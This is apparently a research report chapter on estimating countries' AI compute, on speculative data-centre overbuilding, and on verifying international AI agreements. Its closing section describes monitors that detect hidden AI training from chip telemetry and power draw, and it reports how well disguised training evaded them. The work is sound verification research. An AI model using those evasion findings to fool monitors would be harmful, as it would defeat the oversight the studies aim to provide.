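Epoch AI uses customs records to trace AI chips. This works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, that is roughly 14 million in the United States and 2 million in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

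A more detailed estimate for China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up the different ways in which Chinese users get chips:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote rental of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
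| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total inside China is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The official figure for the end of June 2026 is 2,185 EFLOPS, or 2.185 × 10^21 operations per second, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) indicates that the official series counts 16-bit operations. An H100 performs almost 10^15 of those a second, so the government is claiming about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. The agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI and the official figure is more recent. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat counts of identified Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

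China's share of the world's AI compute also depends on what the analyst counts. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of it at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk adds rented chips, which brings the share to about 14%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow.

Satellite images can provide a check on individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the type, size and number of its cooling units to estimate how much heat the equipment could remove, and from that estimated that the computers in four buildings could draw 286 megawatts. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to judge which chips each building held. They estimated that the three buildings already running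 held about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Another group of nearly identical buildings had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips, so an estimate of the site based only on floor space would have been far too high.

National figures for data centre power are a poorer guide to AI compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, puts the capacity of all American data centres at 56 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2026 and China's at over 24 GW. American capacity is therefore a little over twice China's, while American AI compute is about seven times China's. The ratios differ partly because many data centres run ordinary servers and Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis also says that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by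 a factor of 15.

Export approvals give a rough indication of how much AI compute the Gulf states have. The United States has cleared 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, according to the distributor IBS Electronics. These would amount to about 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.5% of the world total, but the figure excludes any chips that arrived under other licences.

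### What one gigawatt could do

To estimate a need, an analyst has to connect chips to something people use. The usual unit is the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Suppose a country has 100 million AI users and 1 GW of H100s. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 MW, including the servers around them, so 1 GW runs about 770,000. The rest of the calculation is:

FLOP per year = 770,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 30% × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 7.2 × 10^27

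Tokens per day = 7.2 × 10^27 ÷ 365 ÷ (2 × 10^11 FLOP per token) ≈ 99 trillion

The chips' utilisation, the share of their peak arithmetic that does useful work over the year, is 30%. To process each token, the model uses 100 billion numbers, called active parameters, and performs about two operations for each one. Every user could therefore have about a million tokens a day.

Suppose a country of 100 million people has 1 GW of AI computing capacity. ChinaTalk's article *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* assumes that a casual chat user needs about 1,000 tokens a day. At that rate, the country would need about 1 MW, a thousandth of its capacity. If each person instead had an agent, a program that works through long tasks by itself, and the agent used 10 million tokens a day, the country would need 10 GW, ten times its capacity.

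The answer also changes with the technical assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Tokens a day from 1 GW | Tokens a day per user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 trillion | 1 million |
| Utilisation of 10% | 33 trillion | 330,000 |
| Utilisation of 60% | 197 trillion | 2 million |
| 30 billion active parameters | 329 trillion | 3.3 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 9.9 trillion | 99,000 |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents per GW | 192 trillion | 1.9 million |
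| 0.8 million tokens per chip per hour | 15 trillion | 150,000 |

The figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents per GW comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents draw a little over 10 GW. It reflects newer chips, which use less power for the same work. Combining the low utilisation with the largest model gives each user about 33,000 tokens a day. Combining the high utilisation, the smallest model and the newer chips gives about 13 million, nearly 400 times as many, though no assumption in either case is extreme.

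The last row uses the rate that ChinaTalk applied to business customers. That rate is much lower than the chip's arithmetic speed would allow, probably because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching data from memory. This reliance on memory also makes H100-equivalents a doubtful measure of inference capacity. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

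### A check against Chinese use

China publishes enough figures to compare the example with real use. In March 2026, Liu Liehong, the head of its National Data Administration, said that daily use had grown from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025, and then to more than 140 trillion (Cheng, *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities*, 2026). By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). An analyst who had equated China's need with its use in December would have been too low by a factor of five by June.

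An official survey counted 602 million users of generative AI in China at the end of 2025. Dividing 500 trillion daily tokens among them gives about 830,000 each, close to the million that seemed absurd for chat. Few of them can have used that many themselves. Businesses account for a large share of the tokens, and CGTN (2026) attributes the growth partly to agents.

Converting those tokens into a number of chips is just as hard. Producing 500 trillion a day would take 3.9 million H100s at the rate in the worked example, and 26 million, more than the whole world has, at ChinaTalk's rate for business customers. China has only 2 or 3 million H100-equivalents, including those it rents. The average Chinese token must therefore take less compute than either rate implies, perhaps because many tokens come from small models or repeat text that the servers have already processed.

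ChinaTalk's companion article tried to work out China's need from its workloads. It estimated that inference alone would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Because chips that serve users are idle part of the time, it divided this by 55% to get 431,000, then added 128,000 for training, for a minimum of about 558,000. It then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China had bought were working at any moment, which raised the total to 2.8 million.

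This matches the supply count, but that is weak evidence that either is right. ChinaTalk warns that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The last step probably counts some idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. Dividing only the chips in use by 20% would give about 1.4 million. The 20% is a rough judgement, and using 10% instead would raise ChinaTalk's result to 5.6 million, while 30% would lower it to 1.9 million. China's industry ministry reports that 71.4% of the country's computing facilities are in use, though this figure may measure something different, such as occupied racks.

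The calculation could not reveal a surplus, because the step from 558,000 to 2.8 million assumes that most chips are idle. The fivefold difference between the two numbers comes from that assumption. The estimated need also includes 45,000 H100-equivalents for government surveillance, industrial systems and work close to the military, and ChinaTalk has the least confidence in this figure. An observer looking for hidden military work would want to exclude this compute from civilian need, but military AI leaves almost no public trace.

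### Why fuel is easier to count

The Bushehr reactor in Iran needs about 19 tonnes of fuel a year, an amount determined by its power output and the energy in each tonne. It would need about the same amount if enriched uranium were half the price. Iran and its critics disagreed about whether to count Bushehr, but if they had agreed on a list of reactors, an engineer could have estimated the fuel needed to within perhaps 25%.

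Civilian demand for compute has no such limit. When tokens become cheaper, people use them for jobs that were not worth the money before. China's token use grew more than a thousandfold in about two years, although better models and new agents must account for some of that. Research can also absorb any amount of compute, because a laboratory with twice as many chips can run more experiments or train a larger model. A government could cite research to justify almost any cluster, much as Iraq cited an enormous need for animal feed to justify Al Hakam.

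Market demand is an imperfect guide to civilian need, because the size of a shortage depends on the price, and a government that subsidises chips can create one. In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Demand for AI chips also exceeds supply worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Judged by market demand, neither China nor the United States has a surplus, even if some of their data centres are idle. A military programme could also take its chips from a market that was already short of them without leaving any visible excess.

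Countries also sell computing services across borders. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and about 4% of its people because American companies serve customers everywhere. Comparing its compute with domestic need alone would make it appear to have the largest surplus. Chinese companies rent data centres in Southeast Asia, and SemiAnalysis expects their overseas leases to approach 4 GW by 2029. If compute were counted by location, Malaysia would appear to have a surplus, even though part of that capacity meets Chinese need. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) similarly cautions that an AI supercomputer's location does not show who uses it.

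### The Gulf data centres

Of the large builders of compute, the Gulf states have the weakest domestic case for it. Humain, a company backed by the Saudi government, plans to acquire up to 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to IBS Electronics. If these were Blackwells, they would equal about 1.5 million H100s, or three-quarters of the compute now in China. Saudi Arabia has about 35 million people, so at the worked example's rate the chips could produce over 5 million tokens a day for each resident, about 15 times China's use per person in June 2026.

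The UAE's plans are even larger relative to its population of about 11 million. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. On the same assumptions, the campus could produce as many tokens as all of China used in June 2026.

The US and UAE governments presented the Abu Dhabi campus as an export business. American cloud companies would use it to serve customers within 3,200 km, an area with nearly half the world's population. The explanation is plausible because the UAE has cheap energy and money to invest. If an analyst counts foreign customers as part of the declared need, the surplus may disappear. But a government that wanted a cover story could make the same claim, because the world market is large enough to justify a cluster of almost any size.

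Inspectors could test a claim of civilian demand by asking for contracts, like those Britain's THORP reprocessing plant had with its foreign customers. A signed lease from an American company would be good evidence that the demand was real. But it would not show what the customer was running, and an operator can switch its computers from one customer's work to another's far more easily than a reprocessing plant can change its product.

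The American debate over these projects is mainly about security and influence. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. The Gulf monarchies are not democracies, so it is debatable whether building there would help democracies do this. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* discusses what is still uncertain about the partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and recommends replacing individual deals with a general framework. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as targets. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

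These are reasons to worry about who controls the chips and whether they are safe. The Gulf governments' data centres would easily fail a test of domestic need, yet the main concern in the United States is not that the UAE or Saudi Arabia is hiding a weapons programme in them. This may be partly because both governments are friendly to the United States, but American companies also supply and use the data centres, which gives the United States some knowledge of what happens inside.

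### Declaring and counting chips

Researchers who design ways to verify AI agreements mostly avoid estimating need and instead check what chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries report their AI chips and let inspectors visit data centres to count them. Security cameras would then show whether any chips were removed. Inspectors could also monitor chip factories so that new chips were counted from the start.

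Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, while a country can spread a large training run over many sites that don't need to look unusual. Tracking would still miss chips smuggled before the count began. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025 (90% range), so the first declaration would be difficult to check.

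Once inspectors have located the chips, they would use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting:

1. The data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done.
2. Inspectors check the register, for example by rerunning part of the work on computers that both sides trust.
3. They add up the chip-hours that the verified work required.
4. They subtract these from the chip-hours available and ask whether the remainder is enough for a violation.

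For an estimate of civilian need to be useful, the amount of compute it leaves unexplained would have to be small. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors could account for 90% of them, about 88 million would remain unexplained. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on chips of similar speed, so the unexplained time would be enough for about 30 such runs.

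*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second part requires inspectors to account for the use of known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones. The paper describes six methods that could work largely independently: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could begin fairly soon, but the technical ones need more research before they could resist a determined state. Satellite images would have only a supporting role.

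Neither approach requires anyone to decide how much compute a country ought to have. A state could own ten times as many chips as its economy used, and inspectors would be satisfied if they could confirm that the extra chips were idle or doing permitted work. Nuclear safeguards likewise set no limit on a plant's size. Both approaches require far more access than counting cooling towers in satellite images, and governments may refuse it.

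Other 2026 work on chips covers their quantity and location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses ways of verifying where chips are, which would improve estimates of capacity but not of need. In January 2026 the United States adopted a rule that allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, and examines whether this would leave American customers short. ChinaTalk's two articles come closer to comparing a country's compute with its commercial demand, but their purpose was to find out how many chips China had, and they did not treat any excess as a sign of how China intended to use them.

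## Speculative overbuilding of AI data centres

If a country has far more compute than its civilian users need, the excess points to a hidden programme only if innocent builders rarely end up with so much (premise 4). In AI they may often do so, because companies and local governments are building for customers they only expect to have. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole, nearly three times what they spent in 2024 (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026).

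### Why companies build ahead of demand

A company may risk building too many data centres because it would lose only money, whereas building too few could permanently lose it customers to a rival. Suppose that missing a boom would cost a company $300 billion and that building for a boom that never came would cost it $100 billion. It should build if it thinks the chance of a boom is above 25%, even if itthinks a boom is unlikely. Its rivals will make the same calculation about the same customers. If four companies each build enough for 40% of the market, their combined capacity will be 160% of what the market needs, even though each made a reasonable decision. Amazon told investors that spreading its spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity".

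Companies also have to commit themselves years before they know what demand will be. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas and Louisiana from 2028 and 2029. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the AI developer Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity and must pay for 70% of it even if the capacity goes unused.

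A delay to any one component leaves the others idle. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, describes shortages of equipment and labour, and late permits. Amazon is allegedly taking delivery of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware every month although some of its sites lack the power to run it, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Amazon may have plenty of customers waiting for these chips, but an analyst who compared its purchases with its output would still see a surplus.

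Fear of shortage worsens speculative overbuilding because buyers order early and sometimes order twice. MacCarthy explains in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (2026) that some companies ask several utilities for the same power. Utilities call the duplicate requests "phantom" data centres, and lists of planned projects probably include many of them.

Cheap credit lets companies take these risks with other people's money until lenders lose confidence, which may have started to happen. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September.

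### The dispute over a bubble

AI companies' revenue is growing very fast but is still much smaller than the investment. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI was earning over $40 billion a year by August 2026, and Anthropic reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market.

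The gap between that $200 billion and the $730 billion of investment is smaller than it looks, because a data centre earns money for years. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres seven to 40, and about 65% of its infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking. If all four companies divided their spending this way and the buildings lasted 20 years, the investments of 2026 would cost about $92 billion a year in depreciation. Fitzgerald thinks they may spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would add another $126 billion a year. Depreciation alone would then exceed what the whole market earns now, even before electricity and staff, so the investment makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

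MacCarthy accepts that there is a shortage of data centres today, but he expects demand to grow too slowly and predicts a glut followed by a crash, as happened with railways and internet cables. The companies building them also have less cash left after capital spending. This combined free cash flow fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion.

Those who reject the bubble theory can point to demand that still exceeds supply. MacCarthy himself quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that global demand for new data centre capacity will be 56 gigawatts in 2027, against a supply of 51, and that the shortfall will widen to 18 gigawatts in 2028. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong growth at both companies' cloud businesses. Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, doubts that the boom will end for lack of money. But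 some of this demand is less independent than it looks, since AI developers are among the cloud companies' largest customers and have paid partly with investors' money.

The most careful estimate of scarcity is Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which models how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate with a large open model. For short requests, it estimated about 20 billion tokens a second, at least five times Epoch AI's estimate of demand. For the very long requests typical of AI agents, it estimated only 500 million, which may already be too few. Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, demand would use up a fivefold margin in 18 months. However, Epoch AI stresses that its demand figures are very uncertain, and tenfold growth a year can't last long.

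The two sides disagree mainly about the years after 2027. Both could be right, since shortages persuade companies to order too much. *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* (Chen, 2026) reports record demand for chips and fears of overheated investment in the same month.

### China's idle data centres

China has already had one glut of AI data centres. In 2022 the government launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project to put data centres in the west, where energy is cheap, to serve eastern cities. The industry ministry's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* then set annual national compute targets for 2023 to 2025. Local governments, state-backed companies and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, of which over 150 were operating when EMARKETER published *From boom to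 bust*.

A Reuters investigation carried by Malay Mail (2025) is the best account of what went wrong. Its review of procurement documents found that state investment in AI data centres in China rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion (about $3.4 billion) in 2024. A project manager at a server company said investors and local governments built without considering the market because they expected government bodies and state-owned firms to buy the computing power. Many centres in western China were too far from their customers to respond quickly enough, and centres with different makes of chip were hard to combine into one service. Demand also moved from training models to running them, which made remote sites even less useful.

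By 2025 journalists were describing large numbers of empty centres, and three figures circulated widely. They deserve different amounts of trust:

- **Under 5% in use.** This comes from a report by China's State Information Centre, which The Star quoted in *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024). It refers to ordinary processors in privately held servers, so it says almost nothing about AI chips.
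- **Up to 80% unused.** EMARKETER took this from MIT Technology Review, whose reporter Caiwei Chen had it from Chinese news outlets, as AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) makes clear. It covers only newly built capacity, and "up to" allows for any lower number.
- **20% to 30% in use.** Four unnamed people gave Reuters this estimate. They probably knew the industry, but an estimate isn't a measurement, and they may have been repeating the same talk that produced the 80%.

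The government seemed embarrassed by the waste. Its planning agency began a national review, tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted new projects to show a purchase agreement and a minimum level of use. Over 100 projects had been cancelled in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. According to Sixth Tone, the agency aimed to get at least 60% of the country's data centres online by the end of the year. Officials also planned to sell the spare capacity through a state-run cloud service, with centres across the country connected by 2028.

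Demand has since grown enormously, as the surge in token use and Huawei's shortage of chips show. Some of the idle centres have presumably found customers, though the industry ministry's figure of 71.4% in use is too ambiguous to show how many. Those with slow connections or awkward mixtures of chips could stay idle even during a shortage. The latest bad news is that Shanghai's technology-heavy STAR 50 index had fallen about 40% from its midyear peak by late October (Sterling, 2026, *Bubble or Boom?*), but share prices reflect what investors expect to earn and are poor evidence of how many chips are running.

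### Idle chips during a shortage

American figures are no more reliable. The most dramatic is that leading AI laboratories use less than 10% of their chips' capacity. Huxiu's *都在说缺算力，90% 的AI芯片却被「浪费」了？* (2026) traces it to a podcast on which Anjney Midha, who founded an AI infrastructure company, said that utilisation at laboratories like xAI might be that low. Huxiu treats the figure as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum computing speed, of which even the best teams reach only 60% to 70%. A chip that is waiting for data lowers this percentage even though nobody else can use it, so a figure of 10% doesn't mean that 90% of the chips are free.

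Huxiu also cites Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) as evidence that laboratories are hoarding idle chips, but seems to have misread it. Epoch AI argued that the leading laboratories account for less than half of the world's AI compute, and other companies may be using the rest.

VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) at least states its method. In September 2026, 81% of respondents whose organisations ran AI in production said that their AI chips were idle at least half the time. But the survey had only 102 respondents in all, and they gave their impressions. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) that combining three months of the survey gives 385 respondents and a figure of 79%. It explains that many firms bought chips in a panic about shortages and then lacked the skills to keep them busy,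 while their staff paid OpenAI and Anthropic for better models that ran elsewhere. This is a believable account of how chips can be idle at some sites while they are scarce at others. Vendors have an interest in spreading such figures. Stevens's *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (2026) reports that a ScaleOps executive complained at an Amazon conference in December about idle capacity that customers had already paid for.

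### The fibre-optic boom

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was roughly doubling every year. Several of the largest companies, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002.

Much of this "dark" fibre was eventually used. Buyers bought it cheaply after the crash, and much of it later carried streamed video and cloud services. Huxiu repeats a common claim that 95% of it was never used, which is wrong, although estimates of the unused share in the early 2000s were about that high. The percentage also exaggerates the original mistake. Digging a trench costs much more than the fibre, so a sensible company lays many more strands than it needs at first. Engineers then found ways to send far more data down each strand, which left even more of them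 dark.

So an industry can leave nearly all of a product unused for years without any hidden purpose. The AI boom is larger, at 3.6% of US economic output by Parekh's figures, compared with 1.1% for internet and telecommunications investment at its peak. Chips also age much faster than fibre. A server that Google expects to last six years loses a third of its life if it sits unused for two, so a speculator has a strong reason to cut prices and rent it out quickly. A cluster left idle for a long time with no attempt to find customers would therefore be more unusual than a cable left idle in the same way.

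### Telling speculation from a hidden programme

Suppose that 80% of states with a hidden AI programme have surplus compute, and so do 70% of states without one. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.1. If 5% of states have a programme, finding a surplus raises the probability that a particular state has one from 5% to just under 6%. Chips that really are idle may even be slight evidence against a current programme, since it would be using them. They would still suit a government that wanted the option of starting one later.

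Financial losses could be more informative. Losses borne by private investors are good evidence that somebody expected a profit, particularly if the investors were free to refuse. A write-down, in which a company records in its accounts that its data centres are worth less than they cost, is similar evidence, because companies are reluctant to report one and auditors check it. The absence of either means little in China, where the state paid for many of the centres and officials may prefer to hide a failure. Real losses also do not rule out a military customer using part of a data centre.

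A foreign company could test an owner's offer to rent out spare capacity by trying to book most of a supposedly idle centre for a month. If the owner agrees on ordinary terms and the computers perform as advertised, the rented computers can't be secretly doing other work that month. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the owner may be worried about sanctions or unreliable equipment.

The most suspicious sign would be a centre that its owner calls idle but that draws nearly full power. If this were true of 40% of states with a hidden programme and 2% of the others, the likelihood ratio would be 20, and seeing such a centre would raise the probability of a hidden programme from 5% to just over half. An observer would need to set the threshold for "nearly full" carefully, because idle chips still use a good deal of electricity. Power draw is also a poor measure of useful work. Nvidia says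 that as little as 60% of the power a data centre consumes goes to AI work, and that failures and restarts take 10% (Cawley, 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*). The owner might also be running experiments there while waiting for paying customers, which an inspector could check from the centre's records.

High power use at a centre declared idle would expose only a careless government. A more competent one would announce that civilian researchers had filled the centre, and the power readings would match that claim.

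## Cluster layout and total compute as evidence of frontier training

At Al Hakam and Stepnogorsk, inspectors learned more from the design of the buildings than from their size. The same may be true of AI sites. Frontier training, the training of models at or near the highest capability of their time, has usually used thousands of chips wired closely together, while a company can serve its users from many smaller sites. A government that says a cluster is for chatbots but builds one suited to training would need to explain the mismatch. However, layout is becoming less informative, and at best it shows what kind of computing a site does.

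### Why training needs fast links

A training run repeats the same cycle many thousands of times:

1. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch of text.
2. Each group works out how every one of the model's parameters should change to reduce its errors.
3. The groups exchange these proposed changes and average them.
4. Every group applies the average, so that the copies stay identical.

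The next step can't begin until the exchange is over. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that every step also waits for the slowest chip, so one faulty part can hold up the whole run.

If the model has 100 billion parameters and each proposed change takes up two bytes, each copy has to send 200 gigabytes at every step. That would take about 27 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, but four seconds over a single link of 400 gigabits per second, and a cluster has many such links working at once. If a step's arithmetic takes a few seconds, chips on the slow connection would spend nearly all their time waiting.

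Serving users requires much less communication. A user receiving 100 tokens a second needs roughly 400 bytes a second, so the same slow connection could carry replies to about 300,000 people. Their requests are also independent, so two sites serving different users don't need to exchange data. Response time matters more, which favours sites near the users. According to *Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Datacenters* (2022), training can last for days or weeks, but a query often takes less than a second and some services must answer within 200 milliseconds.

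Scher and Thiergart propose turning this difference into a rule. Groups of, for example, 128 chips could have fast links among themselves but only a slow connection to everything else. Such a group could serve a text model but could not usefully join a large training run. The limit might also prevent it from serving images or video. Inspectors could check the arrangement with existing equipment and without seeing any code. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a similar restriction.

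### What an observer could look for

**Chip type and memory.** Training depends more on arithmetic than serving does, so a site full of Nvidia's H20s, which have little arithmetic power, was probably built for serving. Some chips are designed specially for serving, but Scher and Thiergart caution that owners could probably adapt some of them for training. General-purpose chips such as the H100 do both jobs well, so finding them is weak evidence of a site's purpose. Investigators can identify the type of chip from sales records or a visit, but not from satellite images.

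Network equipment is probably the most useful feature inside the building, but it is much better for ruling out training than for confirming it. A site with only slow links between chips is poorly suited to a large training run, whatever its owner intends. If the links are fast, the owner may be training a model, keeping the option to train one later, or serving models so large that each copy occupies dozens of chips. Suppliers and inspectors can identify the equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the more direct method of measuring traffic at the chips or network switches. Frontier training should combine a very large number of chips, steady use near their peak, and distinctive communication patterns.

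**Site size.** Anyone who can buy satellite images can see a large site being built. Large size is slight evidence of training, because serving doesn't need all the chips in one place, but cheap land and power attract large serving centres too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with capacity above 10 megawatts. They doubt that images can distinguish AI sites from other data centres, or always distinguish data centres from factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Six would use satellites to look for hidden sites and five would monitor power consumption, but the proposals don't address whether these methods would still work if the amount of compute that matters became much smaller.

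A site's power supply sets an upper limit on how much compute it can run. Grid operators know the size of each connection, and substations and generators are often visible from above. But the work chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to the figure Scher and Thiergart use, so after five years the same supply could support ten times the compute. A large state could also generate the power itself, and neither a grid connection nor a generator shows what the chips are doing.

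Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling equipment is a good guide to how much hardware is running, as Cottier and Bye showed at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Infrared satellite images may help identify a data centre, because a building full of running chips stays at about the same temperature all day. Steady heat at night might suggest training, since most users are asleep, but the operator could equally be serving customers abroad or running batches of office work.

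Foreign observers outside a site can therefore see mostly how large it is. The features that distinguish training from serving are indoors, except possibly the second-to-second changes in the site's power draw.

### Experiments on recognising training

In 2024 researchers still regarded the problem as unsolved. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) asked whether anyone could reliably classify a chip's work as training, serving or something unrelated to AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cited software that had recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but warned that the result might not apply to frontier work in a commercial data centre. Four studies from 2026 give a better answer:

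| Study | What it measured | Data | Result for undisguised work | Result for disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in chip readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy across all runs, some of them disguised | 43–87% on the hardest kinds |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current supplied to one chip | 1,610 recordings of five seconds | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected for the hardest kind, at least 98% with an extra test |
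| Kimpson | Current supplied to one chip, continuously | 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power entering a whole site | Computer simulation | At least 96% of training detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes for the hardest kind, at least 87% in a day |

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect training from readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They fitted it to examples of training, serving and other work, including scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Over five rounds, they disguised training and improved the classifier in response. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that weren't training. A classifier fitted to one type of data-centre chip was usually more than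 90% accurate on another, which matters because an inspector would rarely have examples from every type of chip. The method depends mainly on the readings being genuine. A site's operator controls the software that reports them, so the chips need protection against tampering.

An external probe avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded the chip running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, then tested a classifier on models it had not seen. The most recognisable part of training was the update to the model's weights. This step depends on memory speed, so the chip's power briefly dips, and nothing equivalent happens when a model is serving users. Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69%.

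*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learned from recordings of the operator's declared work, rather than learning what training looks like, and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within serving, typically three seconds after they began. The method requires complete, uncorrupted recordings. If permitted work is missing from them, the monitor will usually raise constant false alarms, which reveal the fault, but if someone has corrupted them, it can miss training while appearing to work normally.

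The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is excellent for one chip, but across 100,000 monitored chips it would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only to thousands at once, which a large training run should cause, but nobody has tested this on a real cluster. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight data-centre chips together.

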